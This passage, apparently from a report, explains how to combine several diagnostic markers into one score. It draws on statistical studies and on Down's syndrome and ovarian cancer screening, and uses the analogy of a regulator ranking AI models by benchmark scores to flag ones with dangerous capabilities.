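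Positive models may also fall into several types. In another of Bansal and Pepe's examples, one marker was very high in 15% of cases, the other was very high in a different 15%, and neither gave any signal in the rest. The best combined score detected 29% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 24% for a weighted sum. Here the best combined score is close to the higher of the two marker values. A regulator who thinks there are several separate routes to a dangerous capability might therefore prefer the highest benchmark score to the average.

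### Skewed scores

Normal scores are sufficient for a weighted sum to be optimal, but they aren't necessary. Exponential distributions are strongly skewed, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. Suppose that scores on a benchmark are exponential, with a mean of 1 for negative models and 2 for positive ones. The densities are e^(−x) and ½e^(−x/2), so the log ratio is

log likelihood ratio = x/2 − log 2

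This is a straight line. With two independent benchmarks of this kind, the log ratios add, so the plain average is the best possible score. Its AUC is 0.74, compared with 0.67 for either benchmark alone.

Lognormal scores, whose logarithms are normal, are also skewed. If the logarithms have the same covariance matrix in both groups, the best combined score is a weighted sum of the logarithms, not of the raw scores. Suppose the logarithms follow the first row of the table, so the best weights are equal. If one model has logarithms of 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, the totals are 3 and 4, so the second model is more suspicious. But the raw scores are about 20 and 1 for the first model and 7.4 and 7.4 for the second. Their averages are about 10.5 and 7.4, which rank the first model as more suspicious.

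Liu, Liu and Halabi (2011), in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, simulated this kind of mistake with five markers. A weighted sum designed for normal data had an AUC of 0.84. When they exponentiated the same data and applied the method again, the AUC fell to 0.63. Choosing the weights to maximise the AUC raised it to 0.76. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper's means and covariances imply an AUC of about 0.77 for the normal data. But a fall is to be expected, since exponentiating makes the sum depend mostly on a few very large values.

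The log likelihood ratio can be nonlinear even when scores are symmetric and have equal spreads. *On the Optimal Combination of Elliptically Distributed Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the likelihood ratio for t distributions, which are bell-shaped but produce more extreme values than the normal distribution. For one marker with three degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values common, and group centres at 0 and 1, the ratio peaks at about 3.1 for a score of 2.3 and falls to 1.5 for a score of 10. A very high score is weak evidence because both groups occasionally produce extreme values.

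So a weighted sum can do as well as the likelihood ratio even when the scores are skewed, provided the log ratio is linear in the scores or becomes linear after a transformation that the regulator can identify.

### A formula for skewed, correlated scores

*Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* (Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn, 2026) gives a formula that handles skew, unequal spreads and unequal correlations together. It converts each score to a normal scale, separately for positives and negatives, and then measures the correlations on that scale.

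For a score y on benchmark j, let h₁ⱼ(y) be the normal equivalent of its rank among positives, and h₀ⱼ(y) the equivalent among negatives. If a score beats 97.7% of negatives and 50% of positives, for example, h₀ⱼ is 2 and h₁ⱼ is 0, because 97.7% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2 and half of it lies below 0. Let h₁ and h₀ be the lists of these values for all the benchmarks, and Σ₁ and Σ₀ the correlation matrices of the converted scores. Then

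log likelihood ratio = −½ log(|Σ₁| / |Σ₀|) − ½ h₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹h₁ + ½ h₀ᵀΣ₀⁻¹h₀ + Σⱼ log(h₁ⱼ′ / h₀ⱼ′)

The sign Σⱼ in the last term means a sum over the benchmarks.

- The terms h₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹h₁ and h₀ᵀΣ₀⁻¹h₀ measure how unusual the whole set of results would be for a positive and for a negative model. If a model beats 97.7% of negatives on each of two benchmarks, the second of these is 8 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated among negatives, but only 4.7 when their correlation is 0.7. Doing well on both is less surprising if strong results tend to come together.
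- The determinants, |Σ₁| and |Σ₀|, are smaller when the correlations are stronger. They allow for the fact that strongly correlated results are concentrated in a smaller region, where the density has to be higher.
- The slopes, h₁ⱼ′ and h₀ⱼ′, show how quickly a model's converted rank rises with each extra point on benchmark j. They turn densities on the normal scale back into densities per point of the original score.

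If the benchmarks are independent within each group, the formula reduces to the sum of their separate log likelihood ratios. The rest of the formula corrects for dependence. In the previous section's pass/fail example, multiplying the separate ratios ranked two groups of models in the wrong order because it left out this correction.

Fisher's weighted sum is another special case. If positives and negatives have the same correlations, and their converted scores differ only by a fixed shift for each benchmark, the log ratio is a weighted sum of the converted scores. If the conversions are also linear, it is a weighted sum of the raw scores. *On Nonparanormal Likelihoods* (2024) describes ordinary linear discriminant analysis as this kind of special case. But if the groups also differ in spread, the log ratio includes products of converted scores for correlated benchmarks, even when the correlations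 are the same in both groups.

The formula assumes that correlations on the normal scale fully describe the dependence between benchmarks. That would be false if, for example, benchmarks tended to move together only among very high scores. The formula also has many parameters to estimate. Sewak and colleagues describe each conversion with a flexible seven-coefficient curve, so ten benchmarks require 70 coefficients and 45 correlations for each group in the most general version. A regulator with ten positive models would have 100 benchmark results from which to estimate those 115 numbers. Simpler versions in the same paper share the curves or correlations between groups and perform better when data are scarce.

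### What logistic regression can represent

Logistic regression fits the weights directly, without estimating the two distributions. It assumes that the log odds of being positive are linear in the scores, so it can represent the likelihood ratio exactly for normal scores with equal covariance matrices and for the exponential scores above. For answers that follow Rasch's model, or its extension with discriminations, the log ratio generally rises nonlinearly with the total or weighted total. Logistic regression can then rank the AI models correctly, but it can't give the exact ratio.

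Logistic regression on the raw scores alone can't represent curves or interactions, but a regulator can add them by hand by including logarithms, squares and products of the scores as inputs. With squares and products, it can represent the log ratio for any two normal distributions, but ten benchmarks then need 65 weights instead of ten. Adding only products may not be enough. Bansal and Pepe simulated two markers with a correlation of 0.95 among the sick and 0.1 among the healthy. Even when they fitted a logistic model with a product term to 100,000 simulated subjects, it reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with a best possible AUC of 0.90.

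Logistic regression is also less efficient than Fisher's method when Fisher's assumptions hold. Sewak and colleagues put its efficiency at about two-thirds under normality, so it needs about one and a half times as much data for equally precise weights. But it still works for other distributions with a linear log ratio.

When the log ratio isn't linear, logistic regression may not even give a good weighted sum. Meisner and colleagues simulated three lognormal markers and fitted three different weighted sums of them to 400 cases and 400 controls. At a false positive rate of 20%, the logistic regression weights caught 18% of cases, slightly fewer than flagging people at random would. Weights chosen to maximise the AUC caught 24%, and weights chosen to catch as many cases as possible at that false positive rate caught 34%.

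## How estimated likelihood ratios performed on simulated and patient data

Statisticians have to estimate the likelihood ratio from a sample, and they have tested these estimates on simulated and patient data. In a simulation they choose the distributions, so they know the best possible AUC and can measure how far each method falls short of it. With patient data they can only compare methods with each other. In simulations, the AUCs of estimated likelihood ratios and weighted sums have differed by up to about 0.26. On patient data they have mostly differed by a few hundredths, and most of those studies measured the difference in a way that favours flexible scores.

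### Grading a score on the data that produced it

A flexible method can overfit, which means that it fits chance patterns in a sample as well as the real differences between sick and healthy people. Suppose that researchers measure five markers in 50 people, and that no two people have the same results. If they estimated the likelihood ratio by counting, each sick person's results would occur once among the sick and never among the healthy, so the ratio would be infinite. Each healthy person's ratio would be zero. The ratio would have an AUC of 1 on those 50 people but would be useless for a new patient whose results matched none of theirs.

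Practical methods smooth the data and overfit less than this. But the in-sample AUC, which researchers compute on the same people they used to fit the score, still tends to be too high, especially for flexible methods and small samples. The usual remedy is to compute it on held-out people instead.

Dong and colleagues calculated the AUC on the same people they used to fit their method, without holding anyone out. The method assumes that points of equal density form ellipses around the centre of each group, as they do for normally distributed data, but it uses the data to estimate how quickly the density falls with distance from the centre. It first estimates each group's centre and shape, then the fall in density, and finally each person's likelihood ratio.

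They simulated four markers 500 times in each of several settings, and compared their method with a likelihood ratio that assumes normal data and with a weighted sum. With 500 sick and 700 healthy people, the median estimated AUCs were as follows:

| Simulated data | Best possible AUC | Weighted sum | Normal likelihood ratio | Elliptical likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups nearly symmetric | 0.900 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 0.903 |
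| Both groups skewed | 0.885 | 0.840 | 0.866 | 0.877 |
| Sick nearly symmetric, healthy skewed | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.884 | 0.892 |
| Some markers skewed, some not | 0.785 | 0.685 | 0.748 | 0.770 |

The weighted sum does worst in the third row, where its AUC is 0.267 below the best. The two groups have similar means on every marker, but the healthy group's results vary more than twice as much as the sick group's. Results far from the centre in either direction therefore suggest good health, and no weighted sum can represent this pattern. The normal likelihood ratio can, because it includes squares and products of the markers, and it comes within 0.015 of the best AUC even though the data aren't normal. AI models are unlikely to follow this pattern, since the harmless ones would need both the best and the worst benchmark results.

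The other gaps are harder to interpret, because Dong and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights in the simulations. The parameters they give for the second row imply that one of the four markers alone has an AUC of about 0.87, higher than the weighted sum's 0.84. A weighted sum could match that marker by giving the other three zero weight, so either the weights were poor or the printed parameters are not the ones that produced the data.

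The results also show clear signs of overfitting. When Dong and colleagues cut the samples to 200 sick and 280 healthy people, the elliptical method's median AUC rose in all four cases, by 0.007 to 0.020, although a method should do worse with less data to learn from. Its median was then above the best possible AUC in all four cases, which no score can truly achieve, though in one case the excess was only 0.0001. The less flexible normal method gained 0.002 to 0.005, and the weighted sum showed no consistent change. These biases are much too small to explain the weighted sum's shortfall of 0.267, but they are about as large as the differences between the two likelihood ratios.

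### Simulations with new cases

Sewak and colleagues fitted their method (formula in the previous section) to samples of 50, 100 and 200 people, and computed each AUC on 20,000 new cases. They repeated every setting 1,000 times. Half the people were sick in some settings and a tenth in others, so some samples of 50 contained only about five sick people. The researchers compared their method with others, including logistic regression, Fisher's weighted sum and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

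When the four markers were normal and had the same correlations in sick and healthy people, all the methods did similarly well and approached the best possible AUC as the samples grew. Skewed markers hurt logistic regression and Fisher's method, and random forests became unstable in small samples, but Sewak and colleagues' method remained accurate. When the correlations differed between the two groups, a version of their method that estimated separate correlations for each group also did better than logistic regression. But that version was less reliable when few people were sick and the correlations were similar, because it had to estimate more numbers from the same few cases.

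These settings suit the method because the simulated data satisfy its assumptions. Sewak and colleagues also tried data that violated those assumptions. When markers moved together mainly at very high or very low values, no method fully captured the pattern, but the simpler versions of the new method did better than the tree-based methods. When the log odds were linear in the markers, logistic regression and Fisher's method had the least bias, and the new method had only slightly more. So when a weighted sum was the right way to combine markers, a fairly simple likelihood ratio did almost as well, even with samples of 200 or fewer.

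More flexible methods lost more performance. Xu and colleagues fitted curved scores of almost any shape by looking for the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. This difference, called the Youden index, is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The method doesn't estimate the likelihood ratio itself, but with enough data it should flag the same people as a likelihood ratio with a threshold of 1. The table below gives average Youden indices on 2,000 new cases for three training sample sizes.

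| Simulated data | Logistic regression (100 / 250 / 500) | Flexible score (100 / 250 / 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, same correlations | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Skewed | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.65 / 0.70 |
| Log odds depend on powers of the markers | 0.31 / 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.57 / 0.59 |
| Log odds depend on waves and products | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.53 / 0.63 / 0.68 |

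In the last two rows, the right score curves so strongly that the flexible method is clearly better with only 100 people. The skewed data in the second row are probably closer to what a regulator would see. The flexible score needed more than 250 people to outperform logistic regression on those data. Even with 500, it did slightly worse than the 0.71 reached by a weighted sum that Xu and colleagues fitted with the same technique.

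How researchers fit a weighted sum often matters less. In *Entropy Methods on Finding Optimal Linear Combinations with an Application to Biomarkers*, İyisoy and Özdemir (2025) chose weights by three criteria from information theory and tested them on held-out halves of simulated datasets with three to 15 markers. All three did about as well as logistic regression, and a fourth criterion did slightly better on some of the skewed data.

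Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach to Xu and colleagues by simplifying the score. Their min–max score is the highest of a person's marker values plus a multiple of the lowest, so it needs only one fitted number however many markers there are. They simulated 50,000 observations, enough to make overfitting negligible. On the lognormal data from the previous section, where the two weighted sums had AUCs of 0.63 and 0.76, the min–max score had an AUC of 0.85. Exponentiating harms this score less than it harms a weighted sum, because it doesn't change which of a person's markers is highest. On normal data with equal covariances, where a weighted sum is optimal, the min–max score had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the weighted sum. The paper's AUCs are again higher than its stated parameters imply, so the order of the methods is more informative than the AUCs themselves.

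The min–max score also makes sense only if all the markers are on the same scale. Percentages on different benchmarks have the same range, but 80% may be easy to reach on one and nearly impossible on another.

### When some labels are wrong

All these simulations assumed that the researchers knew who was sick. Zheng and colleagues simulated 300 or 600 people per group and gave 0%, 10% or 20% of each group the wrong label. The earlier point that random errors don't change how the likelihood ratio ranks people follows from a short formula. Let L be the true likelihood ratio for a set of results, and ρ the share of labels that are right in each group. The people labelled sick are then a mixture of a share ρ who are sick and 1 − ρ who are healthy, and the reverse holds for those labelled healthy. The ratio between the labelled groups is

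(ρL + 1 − ρ) / ((1 − ρ)L + ρ)

The estimated ratio rises with the true ratio, L, whenever more than half the labels are right. With 10% of labels wrong, true ratios of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are estimated as 1, 4.8, 8.3 and 8.9. The estimate cannot exceed 9, because a tenth of the people labelled healthy are really sick.

With that ceiling, the likelihood ratio no longer fits its simplest model, an exponential function of a weighted sum. In that model, equal steps in the sum always multiply the ratio by the same factor. If each step multiplies the true ratio by ten, starting from a ratio of 1, the first step multiplies the mislabelled ratio by 4.8, the second by 1.7 and the third by less than 1.1.

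Zheng and colleagues compared the exponential model with three methods that assume only that the risk never falls as the weighted sum rises, including their own, which also smooths the data. They measured the typical vertical distance between the estimated ROC curve and the true one for the labelled groups. In their two-marker example with 300 people per group and correct labels, the exponential model was the most accurate, with an error of 0.003 against 0.007 for the smoothed method. With 10% of labels wrong, its error rose to 0.050, the largest of the four, while the smoothed method's rose to 0.028. Doubling the sample reduced the smoothed method's error to 0.020 but the exponential model's only to 0.047, because most of the exponential model's error came from the wrong formula rather than from chance.

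However, wrong labels affected the exponential model's weights much less than its ROC curve. In the same example with 20% of labels wrong, the mean squared error of the first weight was 0.027 for the exponential model, compared with 0.015 for the smoothed method and 0.049 and 0.138 for the other two. Since the weights determine the ranking, a regulator with some wrong labels could still use the exponential model to decide which AI models to assess first, but should not rely on it to estimate how many dangerous ones a given threshold would catch.

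Wrong labels also make every score look worse than it is. If a share 1 − ρ of each group has the wrong label, and the errors don't depend on the markers in any other way, then

apparent AUC − 0.5 = (2ρ − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect score appears to have an AUC of 0.90, and a score with a true AUC of 0.87 appears to have about 0.80.

### The cost of each extra marker

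Zheng and colleagues' smoothed method also estimates the full distribution of the markers in each group, which becomes much harder as markers are added. To estimate how common a set of results is, it counts the people whose results are close on every marker. Suppose "close" means within a window covering a fifth of each marker's range, and people are spread evenly. With two markers, the window contains 4% of the sample, or 400 people out of 10,000. With six, it contains 0.0064%, or less than one person.

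A wider window would include more people but blur real differences in density. The error from blurring is proportional to the square of the window's width. With two markers, halving this error means halving the window's area. Halving the error from chance as well takes four times as many people inside the window, so the researchers need eight times as many in total. With six markers, halving the error from blurring cuts the window's volume to an eighth, and they need 32 times as many people. With ten, they need 128 times as many.

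For a model with a fixed number of parameters and the right formula, halving the error usually takes only four times the data. Zheng and colleagues assume that the risk depends on a single weighted sum of the markers, which gives an intermediate result. The rate proven for their weights and ROC curve implies that halving the error takes eight times the data, however many markers there are.

Sewak and colleagues' method avoids the worst of this problem because it describes the dependence between markers with correlations alone. But when they added columns of random noise to samples of 200 people, every method became less accurate, including theirs. Their version with a single shift per marker and shared correlations declined slowly, and the versions with separate correlations for each group declined faster. They designed the method for up to about ten markers, and consider it usable but strained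 between ten and 20.

For longer lists of markers, they suggest starting with a simpler score. They convert each marker into its own log likelihood ratio, then fit a logistic regression that sets the weights of weak markers to zero. This can represent a curved relationship between one marker and the risk without estimating how the markers depend on each other. They then fit the full method to the remaining markers. On skewed data with group-specific correlations, this did somewhat better than fitting the same kind of logistic regression to the raw markers. On normal data, the two did about equally well.

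### Results on patients

The most informative patient data come from Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Performance of Alpha-Fetoprotein, Protein Induced by Vitamin K Absence, Osteopontin, Dickkopf-1*. They measured four proteins in the blood of 401 people, 208 with liver cancer and 193 with only cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that often precedes cancer. Alpha-fetoprotein was the best single marker, with an AUC of 0.786.

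Jang and colleagues combined the markers by calling a patient positive if any marker exceeded its own threshold. Alpha-fetoprotein alone caught 62% of the cancers at a false positive rate of 10%. The four-marker rule caught 85%, but at a false positive rate of 45%, so the detection rate minus the false positive rate fell from 52 to 40 percentage points. Each marker had a false positive rate of between 9% and 20%, and the combined rate was higher because different markers gave false positives for different patients. A regulator who assessed every AI model that exceeded a threshold on any benchmark would have the same problem, unless the thresholds rose with the number of benchmarks.

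Sewak and colleagues fitted their likelihood ratio to a random half of the same patients, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average AUC with all four markers was 0.832, which is 0.046 higher than with alpha-fetoprotein alone. Most of the improvement came from the second and third markers, since the best three reached 0.826. The protein PIVKA-II was a better marker than osteopontin on its own, but adding it to alpha-fetoprotein helped much less. PIVKA-II had a correlation of 0.83 with alpha-fetoprotein on the normal scale, so it mostly repeated the same information.

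This gain comes from comparing four markers with one, so it doesn't show how much better the likelihood ratio did than a weighted sum of the same four. The version that Sewak and colleagues chose had the highest median AUC of all the methods they tried, but they chose it using the same held-out results, which slightly inflates that AUC.

The results for single markers help isolate the effect of the formula, since there are no weights to choose. Osteopontin had an AUC of 0.660 when used directly, while its estimated likelihood ratio had an average AUC of 0.690 on held-out patients. The ratio probably did better because osteopontin varied much more among the patients with cancer, so unusually low values suggest cancer as well as high ones. For the other three markers, the estimated ratio's AUC was about 0.01 lower than that of the marker itself. The raw values of these markers already ranked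 patients well, and estimating the ratio only added error.

An AUC calculated from the fitted model can also be misleading. Sewak and colleagues calculated that their four-marker score would have an AUC of 0.883 if the estimated distributions were exactly right. This is 0.051 above the held-out figure, a larger difference than the gain from the three extra markers. Part of the reason is that the fitted curves didn't match the highest values of two markers well. For 17 patients, at least one of these markers had reached the most that the laboratory test could measure, much as a strong AI model may get every question on a benchmark right. *On Nonparanormal Likelihoods* treated these values as "at least this high" instead of exact. The estimated dependence between markers stayed the same to three decimal places, so this small number of capped results probably did little harm.

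The other patient studies that report AUCs computed them in-sample:

| Patients | Sick / not sick | Markers | Simpler score | More flexible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, boys only | 75 / 59 | 3 | 0.753 (weighted sum) | 0.759 (min–max) |
| Autism | 71 / 59 | 5 | 0.801 (normal likelihood ratio) | 0.816 (elliptical likelihood ratio) |
| Neural tube defects | 71 / 230 | 4 | 0.63 (weighted sum), 0.69 (normal likelihood ratio) | 0.77 (elliptical likelihood ratio) |
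| Pancreatic cancer | 83 / 326 | 3 | 0.81 (exponential model) | 0.84 to 0.86 (three other models) |

Liu and colleagues produced the first row and Dong and colleagues the second and third. Both used growth-related hormones from the same study of children with autism, but not the same set. The first gap, of 0.006, is negligible with so few children. The second, of 0.015, is smaller than the error a small sick group can cause. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, reducing the sick group from 500 to 200 inflated the elliptical method's AUC by up to 0.020, and the sick group here had only 71 children.

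The largest gap is for neural tube defects, which are malformations of a baby's brain or spine. Dong and colleagues tried to identify affected pregnancies from the mother's levels of vitamin B12, two measures of folate, and choline. The elliptical likelihood ratio beat the normal one by 0.08 and the weighted sum by 0.14. Overfitting probably explains some of the gap, but it would have to be much stronger than in the simulations to explain all of it. Finding out how much of the gap is real would require testing the methods on other women.

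The last row, which uses Zheng and colleagues' data on pancreatic cancer, compares four ways of fitting a weighted sum of three urine proteins to rank patients, rather than comparing weighted sums with curved scores. The standard errors, about 0.02, are too large to tell the best three methods apart. The exponential model's AUC may be lower partly because the model describes the ROC curve poorly, as in the simulations with wrong labels, rather than because it ranks patients worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model failed because they counted 143 patients with other pancreatic diseases as healthy.

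Xu and colleagues did use held-out cases in their study of 345 men, 145 of whom they classed as having a liver disorder. In each of 100 repetitions, they fitted each score to 200 of the 345 men and tested it on the rest. The flexible curved score had the highest Youden index of the methods they compared. But in the public version of these data, the column that separates the two groups appears to mark a split into training and test sets, not a diagnosis. If so, the result doesn't show how well the score detects liver disease.

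That leaves the liver cancer study as the only sound held-out test on patients here. It had about 200 people in each training half, and using four markers instead of one produced a gain of 0.046. The in-sample gains of the likelihood ratio over simpler scores ranged from 0.015 to 0.14, in studies with at least 59 people in each group. The simulated gap of 0.26 came from much larger samples and from distributions that made a weighted sum nearly useless. None of the patient studies tested a likelihood ratio on as few as ten positive cases, the number in the regulator's example at the start. The simpler versions of the likelihood ratio were the safer choice in the simulations that came closest to that number, which had about five to 20 sick people.

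## Medical screening programmes that combine markers

Doctors have used likelihood ratios for decades to screen pregnancies for Down's syndrome, and the method works well. Panels of markers for ovarian cancer looked at least as promising at first, but most turned out no better than the best single marker. This difference depended more on which patients' blood the researchers used than on the formula for combining markers.

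### From a blood sample to a risk

An extra copy of chromosome 21 causes Down's syndrome. To diagnose it before birth, doctors traditionally had to take a sample from the womb, usually through a needle (amniocentesis). This is too expensive and hazardous to offer to everyone, so in the 1980s doctors mostly chose which women to test by age. Testing the oldest 5% would have found about 30% of affected pregnancies.

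Wald, Cuckle and colleagues (1988), in *Maternal serum screening for Down's syndrome in early pregnancy*, added three markers from the mother's blood. Human chorionic gonadotrophin (hCG), a hormone from the placenta, is typically twice as high in affected pregnancies. Alpha-fetoprotein and the hormone oestriol are typically about a quarter lower. The researchers had stored blood from 77 affected pregnancies, and matched each with five unaffected ones by the mother's age, the stage of pregnancy and the time in storage. They calculated a woman's risk in six steps:

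1. Divide each result by the median for unaffected pregnancies at the same stage. The median hCG level at 17 weeks is about 22 units, so a level of 44 becomes 2.
2. Take logarithms of hCG and alpha-fetoprotein, which makes their distributions close to normal. Oestriol fitted a normal curve without this.
3. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the affected pregnancies and another to the unaffected ones. With three markers, each needs three means, three standard deviations and three correlations.
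4. Truncate extreme values. An alpha-fetoprotein result below 0.4 or above 2.5 times the median counts as 0.4 or 2.5, and the limits for oestriol are 0.4 and 1.4.
5. Divide the height of the affected distribution at the woman's results by the height of the unaffected one. This is the likelihood ratio.
6. Multiply it by the odds of Down's syndrome for a woman of her age.

For hCG alone, a result of twice the median gives heights of about 1.54 and 0.78, so the likelihood ratio is about 2. If the woman's risk was 1.3 in 1,000 before the test, the average at the time, it is now about 2.6 in 1,000.

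The division in the first step corrects for the stage of pregnancy, since hCG falls and alpha-fetoprotein rises during these weeks. It also corrects for differences between laboratories. *Prenatal Screening Using Maternal Markers* (Cuckle, 2014) reports that early alpha-fetoprotein tests were not standardised, but their results differed by a constant factor, which the division removes. The choice of scale affects the likelihood ratio only because doctors assume normal distributions rather than knowing the true ones.

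The fourth step, truncation, is necessary because the normal curves fit only the middle of the data. Thirteen of the 385 unaffected pregnancies had alpha-fetoprotein or oestriol results too extreme to fit. Truncation also prevents what Cuckle calls "risk reversal", in which a more abnormal result lowers the calculated risk. This happened in an earlier example, where a score of 5 on both benchmarks was less suspicious than a score of 2 on both.

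The method has changed little since. *A Retrospective Analysis Of Different Contingent Screening Models For Fetal Down Syndrome* (2020), a study from southwestern China, still multiplies the odds for the mother's age by a ratio of two normal curves, though it also adjusts the markers for weight, smoking, diabetes and race.

### How many affected pregnancies the tests find

The table below gives detection rates (true positive rates) at a false positive rate of about 5%. Every test also uses the mother's age.

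| Markers | Wald and colleagues, 1988 | Cuckle, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| None (age only) | 30% | |
| Alpha-fetoprotein | 34% | |
| Oestriol | 40% | |
| hCG | 49% | |
| Alpha-fetoprotein and hCG | 55% | 61% |
| Alpha-fetoprotein, hCG and oestriol | 61% | 65% |
| The same three and inhibin A | | 71% |
| hCG, PAPP-A and a neck scan, in early pregnancy | | 87% |
| PAPP-A and a neck scan, then four blood markers later | | 93% |

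Inhibin A and PAPP-A are two more substances in the mother's blood, and the scan measures fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. Cuckle's figures use one part of the hCG molecule, which distinguishes affected pregnancies better than the whole molecule does.

To find 60% of affected pregnancies, 48 women in every 1,000 would need amniocentesis if screening used all three of the original markers, compared with 201 if it used only age and alpha-fetoprotein. Wald and colleagues estimated that the 153 procedures avoided would have cost about five times as much as the extra blood tests.

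These rates were calculated from the fitted distributions, not observed in a screening programme. The 1988 figures come from only 77 affected pregnancies, and the model has 18 fitted numbers across the two groups. Other early studies were no larger. *The use of free beta-hCG in antenatal screening for Down's syndrome* (1993) had 75 affected pregnancies, and *Screening of maternal serum for fetal Down's syndrome*, which recruited women at 16 centres, had 48 from before 14 weeks. But Cuckle's figures rest on published values, with the means ideally pooled from many studies, and they put the three-marker test within four percentage points of the original estimate. *Antenatal screening for Down's syndrome*, a review, puts the rate at 69% when a scan is used to date the pregnancy. If the first model had badly overfitted its 77 cases, later estimates should have been lower, but they were higher.

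Cuckle trusts calculated detection rates more than those observed in large screening programmes. Some affected pregnancies would end in miscarriage anyway. If the test flags one of these, doctors usually diagnose it and count it as a detection, but if the test misses it, they may never learn that the fetus was affected. The observed detection rate is therefore too high. A regulator who fully assessed only the AI models that a screen flagged would have a similar problem, because dangerous models that the screen missed would go uncounted.

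The table also shows that a better marker can improve detection more than an additional one. The early test with the neck scan detects 87% of cases with three markers, while the later blood test detects 71% with four. At 11 weeks, the average scan results for affected and unaffected pregnancies differ by about two standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for the best blood marker at that stage. The scan is also the only marker uncorrelated with the others. A newer test, which counts fragments of DNA in the mother's blood, detected 99.3% of cases at a false positive rate below 0.16% in women already at high risk. In 2014, Cuckle thought it too expensive for routine use and suggested keeping it for the roughly 15% of women with the highest calculated risks.

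Other programmes save money in a similar way. In one design, women with a clearly high or low risk after the early test stop there, and only the borderline 15% have the later blood tests. This design detects 92% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%, almost as many as testing everyone twice.

### Would a simpler score have done as well?

Wald and colleagues did not compare their likelihood ratio with an average, but their fitted distributions can be used to calculate how well an average would have performed. Suppose doctors ignore age, express each marker in standard deviations from the unaffected mean, and reverse the signs of alpha-fetoprotein and oestriol so that high values always point towards Down's syndrome. The plain average of the three markers then has an AUC of 0.87 and detects 50% of affected pregnancies at a false positive rate of 5%. The weighted sum with the highest AUC reaches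 0.88 and detects 52%.

The likelihood ratio must do at least as well as that, but it should add little. The standard deviations differ between the two groups by about a tenth at most, and the correlations are weak in both, so the log likelihood ratio is close to a weighted sum. The two differ mainly for unusual results. For a 35-year-old woman with a normal alpha-fetoprotein level and very low oestriol (0.4 times the median), raising hCG from half the median to twice the median raises her risk from 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 69, a factor of about 41. If her oestriol is high (1.4 times the median), the same change raises her risk only from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 1,700, a factor of 6.5. A weighted sum would give the same factor in both cases. The factors differ because hCG and oestriol are more negatively correlated in affected pregnancies, but few women have results this far apart.

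So accuracy depends mostly on measuring the right things on the right scale, and less on the exact formula. The likelihood ratio still has a practical advantage because it can be combined with the mother's age without further fitting. Doctors already knew from birth records how the risk rises with age. Someone using an average would have to work out how many points a year of age is worth.

Wald and colleagues argued against a separate cut-off for age. Some doctors wanted to keep offering amniocentesis to every woman above a certain age and to use the blood tests only for younger women. Under that rule, some older women with a low risk would have the procedure while some younger women with a higher risk would not. Separate cut-offs for the markers have the same flaw, because the other results affect how worrying any one result is.

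### Panels for ovarian cancer

Doctors often find ovarian cancer late, when fewer than 30% of patients survive for five years, compared with about 90% when it has not spread. The standard marker is CA-125, a protein in the blood, but *Potential Markers for Detection and Monitoring of Ovarian Cancer* (2011) notes that about a fifth of ovarian cancers produce little or none of it. A panel of markers therefore seemed likely to detect more cases.

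Patient Care Online's *SGO Ovarian Cancer Screening Test Found Highly Accurate* describes early results for a six-protein test from Yale, which detected 97.5% of cancers at a false positive rate of 0.3% in a group of more than 500 volunteers. Of the women it flagged in that group, 99.3% had cancer. The researchers expected that share to fall to 12.6% in the general population, where one woman in 2,500 has the disease. Their calculation allows for the lower base rate but assumes the detection and false positive rates would stay the same.

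The PLCO trial, a large American study of cancer screening, made it possible to test this kind of assumption because it had stored blood from women who seemed healthy, some of whom later developed ovarian cancer. In *Ovarian cancer biomarker performance in prostate, lung, colorectal, and ovarian cancer screening*, Cramer and colleagues (2011) first ranked 49 markers using 180 patients at diagnosis and 660 women without ovarian cancer, then tested the most promising on the PLCO blood. CA-125 was the best. According to the 2014 review *Ovarian cancer screening*, it detected 86% of cancers in blood taken within six months of diagnosis, compared with 73% for the runner-up, a protein called HE4. All the markers did worse in blood taken earlier.

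Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection*, tested five panels of six to eight markers on the same collection. They measured 28 markers without the laboratories knowing which women had developed cancer, and compared 67 women who were diagnosed within a year with 476 who were not. The evaluation had three stages:

- They first applied the panels exactly as their developers had specified them. One did about as well as CA-125 alone, with an AUC of 0.892, and the other four did worse.
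- They then let the developers refit the panels on part of the PLCO data and tested them on the rest. The results were similar.
- Finally, they looked for a new score using all 28 markers. It was no better than CA-125.

The second and third stages are the most informative. Refitting should have corrected any weights that were wrong for the new population, so its failure suggests that the other markers contained little extra information before diagnosis.

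*Proteomic biomarkers in combination with CA 125* (Moore et al., 2012) reports that in women about to have surgery for early ovarian cancer, CA-125 and a set of other proteins had detected 84% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, significantly more than CA-125 alone. In blood samples from the PLCO screening trial, however, seven additional proteins did not differ, individually or together, between women who developed cancer and women who did not, and neither of two ways of combining them with CA-125 improved on CA-125 alone.

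The PLCO data may overstate CA-125's accuracy, because the trial used CA-125 to screen women and so was more likely to find the tumours that produce it. *A Prospective Evaluation of Early Detection Biomarkers for Ovarian Cancer* (Terry, Schock and colleagues, 2016) avoided this by using blood samples from a European study of diet and health that did not screen for the disease. It included 810 women who developed ovarian cancer and 1,939 who did not. CA-125 had an AUC of 0.92 in blood taken within six months before diagnosis, 0.72 one to two years before, and 0.56 two to three years before. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 81%, 27% and 10% of cancers in those periods.

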